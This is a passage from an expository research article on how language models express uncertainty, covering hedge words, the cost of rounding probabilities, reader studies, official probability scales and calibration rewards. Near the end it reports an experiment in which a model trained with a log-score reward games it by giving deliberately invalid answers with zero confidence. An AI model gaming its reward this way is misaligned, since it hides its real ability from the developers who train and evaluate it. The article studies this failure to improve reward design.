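Models may use only a few expressions of confidence because the text they learn from does, in which case preference training is blamed too much. Ulmer and colleagues counted such expressions in several kinds of text and found large differences. The figure 100% is very common in newspapers, often in quotations from people who say they are completely sure, while 50% is more common in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers.

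They also examined 10,000 examples from each of four instruction-tuning datasets. Words of certainty outnumbered words of doubt in all but the Tülu 3 data. In most of the datasets, however, the largest group was expressions that could be either.

Expressions that are common in the text collections also tend to be common in models' answers. Ulmer and colleagues measured the match with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair. For words, τ ranged from 0.33 to 0.53, which means about 67% to 77% of pairs were in the same order, ignoring ties. For numbers, the match was weaker, with τ between 0.06 and 0.47. This is modest support for the explanation. "Probably" is more common than "conceivably" in almost any English text, so some correlation would appear even if training had no bias towards stock phrases. Ulmer and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the models had trained on these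 particular collections.

Word frequencies in the training data can explain why a model prefers particular phrases, but they explain less well why it stops hedging. The base models that Zhou and colleagues tested had learned from text of this kind and still used more words of doubt than of certainty. The Tülu 3 results also count against a simple version of this explanation. Instruction tuning quadrupled that model's confident errors, although its tuning data was the only one of the four sets in which words of certainty were not the majority.

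### An experiment that would separate the causes

The clearest test would start from one base model and vary the instruction data and the rewards independently. Researchers would fine-tune one copy on the usual instruction data and another on the same data with the answers rewritten so that the strength of each hedge matched the base model's intrinsic confidence. Each of these two models would then go through preference training with an ordinary reward model and, separately, with one corrected for its bias against hedges. Copies without preference training would serve as controls.

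The experiment would measure how often each hedge appears at each level of intrinsic confidence, on questions that none of the models saw in training. If stock phrases are the main cause, hedges should already be poorly graded after ordinary instruction tuning, rewriting the data should help, and the choice of reward model should matter little. If preference training is the main cause, hedges should be fairly well graded beforehand, and training with the ordinary reward model should remove the mild ones, while training with the corrected model should keep them. A third arm that rewards only correctness would test the argument from grading.

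Parts of this design already exist. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained copies of one model on the same data using supervised examples (as in instruction tuning), reinforcement learning or DPO. Supervised training gave the best calibration, with an error of 3.4 points. Its AUROC was 0.88, compared with 0.81 for reinforcement learning. But the starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had already gone through reinforcement learning, and the experiment measured calibration and discrimination, not hedges. Lamparth and colleagues also started from a tuned model when they varied the reward. Llama-3.1-8B would be a better starting point because its base version is available, and the Tülu 3 release includes the data used to train it further and a checkpoint for every stage.

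## What is lost when a probability is reduced to three levels

A forecaster who says p when the true chance is q adds (p − q)² to the expected Brier score. We can use this to calculate how much having only three levels should raise the score, before looking at any real forecasts.

### The average loss

Suppose that a forecaster's beliefs are correct and spread evenly from 0 to 1. If she rounds each belief to the midpoint of one of k equal bands, like the consistent speaker in the round-trip test, her error is at most 1/(2k) in either direction, and the average of its square is

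1/(12k²).

With one level, this is 1/12 (0.083). With three it is 1/108 (0.009), and with seven it is 1/588 (0.002). Exact beliefs would score 0.167 on average, because the events are uncertain, while always saying 50% would score 0.25. The last column below shows how much of the 0.083 advantage of exact beliefs over always saying 50% each set of levels keeps.

| Levels reported | Added to the Brier score | Advantage kept |
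|---|---|---|
| 50% only | 0.083 | 0% |
| 25% and 75% | 0.021 | 75% |
| 0%, 50% and 100% | 0.021 | 75% |
| 17%, 50% and 83% | 0.009 | 89% |
| Seven, evenly spaced | 0.002 | 98% |

Tversky's three settings, taken literally as 0%, 50% and 100%, are no more accurate than two well-placed levels. A forecaster who picks the nearest setting is off by between 0 and 0.25, and the average squared error is 0.25²/3, or 1/48.

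More than half of this loss comes from how the three levels are placed. The events she calls "won't happen" have chances between 0 and 25%, so one in eight of them happens. A listener who knows her record can read "won't happen" as 12.5% and "will happen" as 87.5%, which cuts the loss from 0.021 to 0.013. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) gives the general rule that, for any fixed grouping of forecasts, the Brier score is lowest when each group's forecast equals the share of its events that happened. If she also moves the boundaries between her levels to one third and two thirds, the loss falls to 0.009. No listener can recover the rest, because she uses the same words for a 35% chance and a 65% chance. In the terms of *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), relabelling a group improves reliability, and dividing the scale into more groups improves resolution.

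The choice of levels matters even more under the log score. Exact beliefs score 0.50 on average and three well-placed levels score 0.53, but the literal settings score infinity if any event labeled "won't happen" occurs.

### Why a small average can hide a large loss

Suppose protecting a house from a flood costs 5 and an unprotected flood costs 100. Protection is worth buying if the chance of a flood is above 5%. At 1%, the owner should go without it and lose 1 on average. At 20%, he should pay 5 rather than lose 20 on average.

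Now suppose his forecaster calls both the 1% and the 20% chances "unlikely", and that they are equally common. The average chance behind the word is 10.5%, so his best policy is to buy protection every time, at a cost of 5. With exact probabilities, his average cost would be 3. If he takes "unlikely" to mean that he doesn't need protection, his average cost is 10.5. Yet reporting 10.5% in place of the two exact probabilities adds only 0.009 to the Brier score, about the same as the average loss from three well-placed levels.

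For the same owner, it makes no difference if a forecaster reports every chance between 40% and 60% as "maybe". Rounding hurts him only when it moves a probability across his threshold. In general, if the reported p and the true q lie on opposite sides of a threshold t, the wrong choice costs |q − t| for each unit of potential loss. Adding this up over all the thresholds between p and q gives

(p − q)²/2.

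The Brier loss is therefore, apart from the factor of two, an average over decisions whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. This is the wrong average for someone who insures against rare disasters, because he faces only low thresholds. Other proper scoring rules weight the thresholds differently. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained forecasting models with five rules, including one whose weight peaks at 12.5%.

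Friedman and colleagues argue that changing an estimate by a few points will often not change a decision about a drone strike or special forces mission, but officials make many of these decisions and can't always know in advance which ones a few points would change.

### What rounding did to 888,328 forecasts

Friedman and colleagues ran the largest test of these losses on real forecasts. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, a team of volunteers who competed in tournaments run by IARPA, an American agency that funds intelligence research. The project randomly assigned some volunteers to teams, and some to an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning. Each year it named the best 2% "superforecasters".

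Friedman and colleagues rounded every forecast to the midpoint of its band under four schemes. The two-level scheme represents phrases such as "we judge", which imply only that a statement is more likely true than not. The three-level scheme represents low, moderate and high confidence. Analysts do use this scale for probabilities. In a 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the American election, the CIA and FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". The other two schemes have seven levels, one with equal bands and one with the unequal bands that the Director of National Intelligence recommended in 2015.

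They treated each question as a single observation, because forecasts on the same question are not independent. If a group's average Brier score on a question rose from 0.160 to 0.200, they counted that as a 25% loss. The table gives the mean loss across questions, with the median in brackets.

| Scheme | All forecasters | Untrained, working alone | Trained, in teams | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
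| Two levels | 31.4% (22.1%) | 15.0% (9.9%) | 48.6% (30.1%) | 562% (142%) |
| Three levels | 11.8% (7.3%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 236% (55%) |
| Seven equal levels | 1.9% (1.2%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 40.4% (10.2%) |
| Seven levels, 2015 scheme | 0.7% (0.9%) | 0.5% (0.6%) | 0.8% (0.9%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |

Reducing forecasts to three levels made every group less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most. The percentage losses for superforecasters are enormous partly because some of their original scores were close to zero. A forecast of 98% scores 0.0004 if the event happens. Rounded to 83%, it scores 0.028, which is about 70 times as much but still small. A few questions on which superforecasters were nearly certain, and right, can therefore dominate the mean.

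The 2015 scheme confirms how much the position of the levels matters. It has no more levels than the equal scheme, but its end bands are much narrower, with "remote" covering 1% to 5% and "almost certain" 95% to 99%. The narrower bands reduced superforecasters' mean loss from 40.4% to 6.1%. Forecasts bunch near the ends of the scale, and 19% of those in the data were exactly 0% or 100%. This bunching is probably the main reason the overall loss with three equal levels was 11.8%, when it would have been only 5.6% if beliefs were evenly spread.

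### Losses near 0 and 1

Friedman and colleagues also broke down the losses from reducing forecasts to seven equal levels by where the original forecast lay on the scale. For superforecasters, the mean loss was 1.8% in the middle band and 85.8% in the two end bands. For forecasters as a whole, it was 1.3% in the middle and 3.4% at the ends, although the median score at the ends improved slightly. Under the log score, the median at the ends improved by 7.5% for forecasters as a whole but worsened by 55% for superforecasters.

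The end bands have midpoints of about 7% and 93%, so rounding replaced every 0% with 7%. This corrected for ordinary forecasters often being too sure of themselves, but it erased real distinctions that superforecasters had made between unlikely events and almost impossible ones.

Percentage losses exaggerate the contrast between the ends and the middle of the scale, because the scores at the ends are smaller to begin with. Reporting 7% for a true 1% adds 0.0036 to the Brier score, and so does reporting 56% for a true 50%. The log score, however, rises by 0.042 for the first error and only 0.007 for the second. By that measure, people who round in the middle of the scale but not near its ends, as about half of the respondents in the American survey do, are being vague where it adds least to their score.

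Easy questions don't explain the results. Friedman and colleagues excluded forecasts made in a question's last two weeks that were within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%, and found broadly the same pattern at all time horizons. But the average forecast came 76 days before its question closed, so the data don't show whether fine distinctions help when forecasting several years ahead.

The tournament's forecasters gave numbers, which the study rounded to represent verbal phrases. It assumed that a reader would take each phrase to mean the midpoint of its band. People interpret the same phrase very differently, so forecasting in words probably loses more information than these figures suggest.

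### How many levels forecasters need

For each question, Friedman and colleagues found the smallest number of levels at which rounding did no statistically detectable harm. The average was 6.1, and on 42% of questions it was more than seven. They made the same calculation for each forecaster, and the average superforecaster needed 11.3 levels. Their regression gives about three levels for an otherwise average man who is not a superforecaster and has no training and no team.

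That last figure is only weak support for Tversky, because a small loss is hard to detect in one person's forecasts. People who answered more questions tended to need more levels, partly because a larger sample makes small losses visible. Forecasters who had the hour of training also needed about 0.7 more levels, and those who worked in teams needed about 0.4 more, but education and numeracy made no detectable difference.

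People use more than three levels when they can choose their own. The forecasters in the project used an average of 22 different percentages in its second year and 30 in each of the next two, according to Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*. About a quarter of all forecasts were not multiples of five.

### Whether the extra digits are noise

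Defenders of coarse scales usually argue that the extra detail is spurious. Lowenthal, a veteran of American intelligence, asks in a textbook quoted by Friedman and colleagues how a 7-in-10 chance differs from a 6-in-10 chance, beyond greater conviction. Mellers and colleagues trace the objection to the "congruence principle", which holds that people should be only as precise as they can justify.

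We can test this objection by rounding a forecaster's probabilities. Suppose the forecaster gives some events 42% and others 58%, and we round both to 50%.

- If the events happen 42% and 58% of the time, the digits are accurate and rounding adds 0.0064 to the Brier score.
- If both groups happen 50% of the time, the digits are pure noise and rounding improves the score by 0.0064.
- If they happen 46% and 54% of the time, half of the difference is real and rounding changes nothing.

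Rounding therefore makes scores worse only when more than half of the finer difference is real. Even if rounding does no harm in a test, the extra digits may still be useful. In the last case, moving the forecasts to 46% and 54% gives the best scores, better than either the original numbers or the rounded ones.

Rounding also gives erratic results in small samples, because it can move each forecast towards or away from its outcome by chance. A smoother method is to add random noise to the forecasts and measure how much noise it takes to make the scores worse.

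1. Convert each forecast into log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). With logarithms to base 2, adding one bit doubles the odds, which takes 50% to 67% and 98% to 99%.
2. Add a random amount between −s and s, convert the result back into a probability and score it.
3. Repeat this many times, average the scores, and increase s until the average is noticeably worse than the original score. That value of s is the estimate of the forecaster's precision.

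Working in odds has the advantage of treating a step from 99% to 99.9% as large and a step from 54% to 55% as tiny. The method also avoids the jumps, because more noise always makes the log score worse.

Adding noise to forecasts worsens the average score by the same amount for an expert and a guesser who gave the same probabilities. A forecast's log score if the event happens and its log score if the event doesn't happen differ by its log odds (in natural logarithms). Noise that averages zero leaves the average log odds unchanged, so it worsens both scores equally. The Brier score has the same problem if the noise is added directly to the probabilities, because the score then worsens on average by the variance of the noise. Adding noise can show how sensitive a set of scores is to disturbance, but not whether the digits contained information. Finding that out requires checking whether events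 given a 58% chance happen more often than events given a 42% chance, and by how much.

### Saying how firm an estimate is

Some people round out of modesty. Someone who puts the chance of a famine at 12% after five minutes' thought may worry that the figure sounds like the result of a study, and so say "10%" or "unlikely" instead. This hides their best estimate to signal that it is rough. Multiplying the 10% by the number of people at risk then gives an answer that is a sixth too low.

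A forecaster can instead give the exact estimate and say how firm it is, as in "12%, but another five hours' work would probably move it by about 6 points." Someone who is unsure of a probability can still have a best single number. If the true chance is equally likely to be 5% or 19%, reporting 12% gives the best expected Brier score.

Firmness matters separately because it tells the listener whether to find out more. Suppose that the owner of the house hears that the chance of a flood is 4%. If that figure is firm, he should go without protection and accept an average loss of 4. But suppose that a survey of the site would change the estimate to 1% with probability three quarters, or to 13% with probability one quarter. He would then buy protection only in the 13% case, and his average cost would be

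0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 = 2.

The survey is worth up to 2 to him when the estimate is soft and nothing when it is firm. "Unlikely" gives him neither the probability nor a reason to order the survey. Stating whether the estimate is soft or firm would also clear up an ambiguous 50%.

Giving a numerical probability with a qualification takes more words, and a rough answer is good enough for most everyday questions. A listener may also hear "12.4%" as a claim to expertise and ignore the qualification. That risk justifies dropping the decimal, which hardly affects accuracy, but not replacing the number with "unlikely".

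### The missing test on language models

No study seems to have rounded language models' forecasts in this way, although plenty of suitable forecasts exist. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) collected five forecasts per question from each of 12 models on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. She notes that superforecasters make finer distinctions than other people, but doesn't measure how fine the models' distinctions are. The data from *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) are too coarse to use, because the models gave probabilities on a scale from 1 to 10, which already rounds them.

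Turtel and colleagues estimated how much of their models' forecasting error came from bias, from missing information and from noise, meaning variation unrelated to the outcome. Noise is easier to measure in a model than in a person, because researchers can repeat a question to a model without it remembering its last answer. If five forecasts for one event range from 55% to 70%, the second digit of each is partly noise. Averaging the five removes much of that noise and keeps the finer information that rounding would discard.

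A rounding test for models could go as follows.

1. Collect forecasts from 0 to 100 on events that happened after the model's training data ended, and don't show it market prices. Average several forecasts per event, and also keep the single ones.
2. Round them to 0%, 50% and 100%, to three equal bands and to seven. Dai and Wang's results on quiz answers suggest that rounding to the nearest 5% would change little, since models mostly give multiples of five anyway.
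3. Add a scheme with three levels that researchers fit to half of the questions and score on the other half. This separates the loss from having few levels from the loss from badly placed ones.
4. Compare the Brier score, the log score and the cost of decisions at a few thresholds, such as 5%.
5. Within each band, measure how much the share of events that happen rises with the forecast.

If the model has only three levels of belief, the fitted scheme should lose nothing, and the rise within each band should be close to zero.

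Errors in the recorded outcomes could distort the result. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows that a constant rate of such errors can give forecasts kept away from 0 and 1 a better log score than the true probabilities. If researchers record 2% of outcomes wrongly, about 2% of the events with a true chance of 0.1% will appear to happen, so rounding 0.1% forecasts up will look like an improvement.

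For a calibrated model with evenly spread forecasts, the test would need about 570 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the loss from three levels, and about 3,100 for seven. Turtel and colleagues tested their models on 965 questions, which would be enough for three levels but not for seven.

A large loss from rounding also requires a good forecaster. Before its forecasting training, GPT-OSS-120B, the model that Turtel and colleagues used, had a Brier score of 0.186, only slightly better than the 0.204 it would have scored by giving every event the average rate of 28.5%. Such a model has little accuracy to lose from rounding, just as untrained people lost much less than superforecasters.

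The Kalshi forecasts that Nel collected from Claude Opus 4.5 hint at what such a test might find. Replacing every forecast between 20% and 59% with 34%, the share of those events that happened, would have improved the model's score. But the 34% was calculated from the same outcomes used to compute that score.

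## How readers respond to words and to numbers

A more precise probability helps readers only if they understand the difference and can use it. Some officials worry that numbers do harm, because "65%" looks like the result of a calculation and may lead a commander to take a risk that he would not have taken if he had read "likely".

### What numbers did to officials' decisions

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this worry on 407 national security officials, most of them senior American military officers, and on 3,017 people recruited online. In one experiment, participants read about a proposed hostage rescue, drone strike or military aid mission. Some saw the chances described with phrases from a seven-step scale, from "remote" to "almost certainly", and others saw percentages. They then rated their support for acting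 and for waiting for more information, each on a seven-point scale.

Support for acting was no higher with numbers than with words, and in two groups it was lower. Among the 1,458 online participants, it was 0.45 points lower with numbers. Among 199 officials who read only the hostage case, support for acting averaged 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting averaged 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. Another 208 officials read all three cases, and the format made no significant difference to their overall support. Participants were about equally confident in their decisions with either format.

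It is less clear that numbers made people more careful, because the two versions may not have conveyed the same odds. The researchers divided the scale into seven equal bands and took a round number near the middle of each, so "unlikely" became 35%. People usually read "unlikely" as about 16%, according to the averages from Mosteller and Youtz. In the hostage case, this phrase described the risk of wounding or killing civilians. The hostages were "likely" (65%) to be at the site, and if they were, soldiers were "very likely" (80%) to get them out alive, which makes the chance of a rescue

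0.65 × 0.80 = 52%.

It would be 59% with the usual readings of those two phrases, 69% and 85%. People who saw numbers may therefore have judged a less promising mission with twice the risk to civilians. But the word version showed the seven phrases in order on a scale, which may have brought some readers closer to the intended meanings.

Numbers had a clearer drawback for the people who gave the estimates. In another experiment, 208 officials and 1,561 online participants judged the chances that statements were true, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Compared with those who chose among the seven phrases, those who answered in percentages were more overconfident, and their Brier scores were worse by 14% among officials and 11% in the online group. Officials who used numbers gave answers that were on average 26 points away from 50%, compared with 19 points for those who used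 words. The format made no significant difference among participants who scored better than the median.

To compare the formats fairly, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser reduced the percentages to the same seven levels before scoring them. The result therefore shows that asking for numbers changed people's judgement, but not whether finer distinctions are valuable. The overconfidence may be easy to reduce. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports that two minutes of training significantly improved performance in a study of 1,894 officials.

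### Why people choose coarse answers

A coarse answer is more likely to be right, and a precise one is more useful if it is right. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, studied how people weigh these aims by having them rank estimates of quantities in order of preference. The rankings fitted a model in which the costs of error and vagueness add up. In its simplest form, if the truth is t, an estimate with midpoint m and width g costs

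|t − m|/g + α ln g,

where α is the weight a person gives to informativeness. The fraction measures the error relative to the width of the estimate, and the logarithm makes wider estimates cost more.

Suppose two cities are 700 km apart. One person estimates 720 to 760 km, which excludes the true distance, and another estimates 500 to 1,300 km, which includes it. With α = 1, the narrow estimate has a penalty of 1 + 3.7 = 4.7 and the wide one has a penalty of 0.25 + 6.7 = 6.9, so the narrow estimate is better. The wide estimate is better only if α is below 0.25.

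The formula also shows why a speaker might choose to be vague. If he expects his midpoint to be off by s on average, the width with the lowest expected cost is

g = s/α.

Someone who is twice as unsure should give a range twice as wide. A coarse answer can therefore be reasonable when the speaker knows little, and the listener can infer something from it about how much the speaker knows.

People do not always make their answers vague enough to be confident in them. *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (2008) found that people who knew too little to be both informative and confident often gave an informative answer anyway, although they were free to be vaguer. They could avoid the conflict by answering "don't know" when that option was available. In a forum post, Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author use the same trade-off to argue that people who give overly narrow ranges are not necessarily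 overconfident, since they may simply want to be informative.

Yaniv and Foster suggest that the trade-off extends to predictions and diagnoses, but a single outcome can't prove "likely" wrong the way the true value can prove a range wrong. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser note that analysts can reinterpret a vague word after the event to deflect criticism. "Maybe" therefore appeals partly because it protects the speaker, which doesn't help the listener.

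### What people infer from a model's explanation

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of a model's confidence its answers convey to readers. Each of the 301 participants read 40 answers from a model and estimated the chance that each one was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers calculated each model's confidence from its token probabilities, which the participants did not see.

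In the main comparison, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations, and another 179 read answers that began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The researchers varied the phrase independently of the model's confidence, then kept only the estimates for which the two matched, to simulate a model that hedged faithfully at three levels.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
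|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error (points)** | | | |
| Model's token probabilities | 10 | 15 | 14 |
| Readers of ordinary explanations | 26 | 29 | 17 |
| Readers of matching phrases | 15 | 23 | 11 |
| **AUROC** | | | |
| Model's token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Readers of ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Readers of matching phrases | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Readers of the ordinary explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and they greatly overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. Three matching phrases closed between a third and two thirds of the AUROC gap between readers and models.

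These gains are somewhat inflated, because Steyvers and colleagues chose the cut-offs between the phrases that gave the best results on the same data. But the improvement doesn't depend entirely on that choice. For GPT-3.5, the average AUROC over all the cut-offs they tried was 0.65, still better than 0.59.

With the best cut-offs, "somewhat sure" covered only a narrow range of confidence: 65% to 75% for GPT-3.5, 50% to 70% for PaLM 2 and 50% to 60% for GPT-4o mini. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from separating "sure" from "not sure". The experiment didn't test a scale with more than three levels, so it can't show whether readers would have gained from a finer one.

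Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer without helping them judge whether it was correct. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words, and its short ones had a median of 34. Across the three models, readers' AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the answer and the model's confidence. A model that explains a wrong answer at length can therefore widen the gap between its own confidence and the reader's.

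Matching phrases improved participants' judgements of the model but not their own answers, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help someone who has no better one. On the multiple-choice questions, where participants also had to choose an answer themselves, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right in 33% of cases, and the model was right in 39%.

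Knowing how confident a model is can help readers more when they have another way to find the answer. Players in the trivia game run by Zhou and colleagues could look an answer up when the agent sounded unsure. Fregosi, Vicente Holgado and colleagues had 184 people solve logic puzzles with advice from an AI system, and well-calibrated confidence scores raised the accuracy of their decisions by 20%. People can rework a puzzle when the advice looks doubtful, which may explain why the puzzle solvers gained more than the participants in the multiple-choice test.

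### "High confidence" or 85%

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of words and numbers. Each of 5,151 American adults saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer, about plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was correct in half of the designs. Depending on the group, it came with a label of high or low confidence, a more prominent version of that label, a figure of 85% or 30%, sources with confident or doubtful wording, sources alone, or nothing.

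People who saw high confidence (85% or "high") rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and people who saw low confidence (30% or "low") rated it at 3.62, a difference of only 0.15 points. The four ways of expressing confidence did not produce significantly different accuracy ratings. People trusted answers slightly less when confidence was given as a percentage rather than a plain label, but this difference disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right.

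The experiment's design probably understates how much confidence indicators can affect readers. Each person saw only one answer, so nobody could compare an 85% with a 30%. Nobody had to act on the answer, so the experiment measured trust rather than reliance. It also used only two percentages, so it tested the format and not finer gradations.

Interviews with eight chatbot users suggest another reason for the weak effect. Some took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during a single interview. One participant took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked its answer, so she would not need to. A reader who makes this mistake could rely on an answer more because of an accurate "85%".

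More detail about uncertainty can backfire in other ways. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) varied where an answer showed its uncertainty. Marking individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often without helping them detect errors. Marking relations made people click fewer links and search the web less. Hedging can also lower trust indiscriminately. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedging made users less confident and less likely to accept answers, but no more accurate.

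### Official scales

Institutions that communicate probabilities in words often publish a scale that fixes what the words mean. Two of the best known are the scale the US Director of National Intelligence adopted in 2015 and the one from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

| US intelligence | Range | IPCC | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
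| almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| very unlikely | 5–20% | very unlikely | 0–10% |
| unlikely | 20–45% | unlikely | 0–33% |
| roughly even chance | 45–55% | about as likely as not | 33–66% |
| likely | 55–80% | likely | 66–100% |
| very likely | 80–95% | very likely | 90–100% |
| almost certain | 95–99% | virtually certain | 99–100% |

The American intelligence bands do not overlap, but some of the IPCC's contain others, so anything the IPCC calls "very likely" is also "likely". A 60% chance is "likely" on the American scale and "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's.

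Practice varies more than the American scale suggests. In a 2015 memorandum, the Defense Intelligence Agency listed 34 terms for its analysts and told them not to express likelihood as percentages. The agency grouped "possible", "might" and "unknown" under "undetermined", which preserves Kent's distinction between an even chance and no estimate.

A graded scale of probability words helps little if readers don't know it. Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World*, tested how people in 24 countries read sentences from IPCC reports. People who saw only the words took them to mean probabilities closer to 50%, and so closer to "maybe", than the IPCC intended. When the numerical range appeared next to the word, people's readings were closer to the official meanings and they distinguished the phrases better.

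Another remedy is to build the scale from evidence about what readers take each term to mean. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) did this in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, and readers understood the resulting scales better than those of the IPCC, the US National Intelligence Council and British Defence Intelligence. The simplest lesson for a language model is to print the range with the word, as in "likely (55–80%)", because users can't be expected to know which scale the model follows.

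### What developers ask of their models

In the first version of its *Model Spec* (2024), a document on how its models should behave, OpenAI ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking favors hedging when the model is likely to be wrong, but it treats all hedges alike. In 2025 OpenAI added a rule of thumb that the model should communicate uncertainty when this would, or should, affect what the user does.

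In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to be calibrated, to acknowledge uncertainty when relevant, and not to convey a belief with more or less confidence than it has. The last requirement is close to a demand for faithfulness. Unlike the IPCC, neither company assigns a percentage to each probability word.

### When finer statements are worth making

OpenAI's rule of thumb is a good reason to leave numbers out of many answers. If someone asks out of curiosity which year a film came out, the difference between 85% and 95% confidence will rarely change what they do. The model can answer plainly if it is nearly sure and add "I think" if it is not. According to Ulmer and colleagues, listeners can find needless precision pedantic, and people with poor numeracy may misread the numbers.

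In a survey of 1,000 Americans by Warren and colleagues, 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health advice, compared with 59% for everyday information and 42% for games and role-playing. In the team's interviews, participants often found "high confidence" enough for simple questions but wanted percentages for complex or serious ones.

A poor estimate is also a reason to use a simple hedge, which claims less than a number. If a model assigns 95% to most of its answers, adding the figure to each one mainly gives readers the false impression that each answer was assessed individually. The interviews show that some readers also take a high number as proof that the answer was checked.

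The case for finer statements is strongest when the estimate is good and a decision depends on it. Good forecasters lose the most accuracy when their estimates are rounded to three levels, and rounding can hide whether a risk is above or below the point at which the reader should act. Ulmer and colleagues cite research in which speakers generally preferred to express probabilities in words, while listeners preferred to receive numbers.

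Honest gradations of confidence can also protect trust. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants' trust fell by an average of 1.4 points on the five-point scale when they learned that an answer was wrong, and it fell further if the answer had expressed high confidence. Developers who want people to keep using a model after its mistakes therefore have a reason to let it sound less sure.

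The two cases conflict when the estimate is poor and the decision is important, as with the dose of a drug on which the model is unreliable. The reader then needs to know that the estimate is rough and where to check it, since the warning helps only if he has a better source.

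## Rewarding accurate probabilities

A finer scale helps readers only if its numbers are accurate, and developers can train a model for accuracy directly. The model answers a question or forecasts an event, and states a probability. Developers score that probability once they know the right answer or the outcome, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Nobody has to judge whether an answer sounds cautious enough, so a general dislike of hedges can't distort the reward.

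### Why honesty earns the most

Suppose an answer has a chance q of being right and the model outputs a confidence of p. The usual reward for correctness alone averages q whatever p is, so it does not train the model to report doubt.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed this by subtracting the Brier score from the usual reward. A right answer then earns 1 − (1 − p)² and a wrong one earns −p². The expected reward is

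q[1 − (1 − p)²] − (1 − q)p² = 2pq − p² = q² − (p − q)².

The term (p − q)² is the penalty for inaccurate confidence, and it is zero only when p equals q. A model with a 70% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.49 if its output confidence is 70%, 0.45 if it is 50%, and 0.40 if it is 100%. The term q² rises with q, so a model with accurate confidence gets the highest average reward by giving the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards.

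The squaring is essential. If the penalty were the plain distance between p and the outcome, its expected value would be

q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + p(1 − 2q).

When q is above 50%, the expected penalty falls steadily as p rises, so the best policy is to say 100% for everything more likely than not and 0% for everything else. A model trained with this penalty would learn to use only those two levels.

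Rewards for admitting ignorance have a similar limit. If "I don't know" earns 0.5, the model should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 50%, and it gains nothing by distinguishing a 55% chance from a 95% chance. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way and then asked it to state its confidence as a number, its calibration error was 31 points, compared with 3 for a model trained with RLCR.

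Replacing the Brier score with the log score can reward a model for being wrong on purpose. If a model's answer has probability q of being correct and the model reports q honestly, its average reward becomes q + q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q), which is negative when q is below about 65%. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets a reward of exactly zero, which is better than an honest attempt at a hard question. This failure occurred in a small experiment in which a model saw up to five random draws and had to predict the next one from five options. The model trained with the log score nearly always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence, and its accuracy was 0%, compared with 34% for the model trained with the Brier score. On ordinary questions, the log-score model did not fail this way, and its accuracy was only slightly lower than the Brier-score model's.

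### How RLCR works in practice

Damani and colleagues mainly trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs.

1. The model receives a question and eight paragraphs. Both of the necessary paragraphs are present for a third of the questions, one for another third and neither for the rest, so the model often has to guess.
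2. It writes 32 responses. Each contains some reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1.
3. A program compares each answer with the correct one and calculates the reward.
4. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each reward with the average for the 32 responses. It makes the responses above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

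If two responses give the same wrong answer, one with 90% confidence and the other with 40%, they receive rewards of −0.81 and −0.16, so training favours the second without needing a label for the correct confidence.

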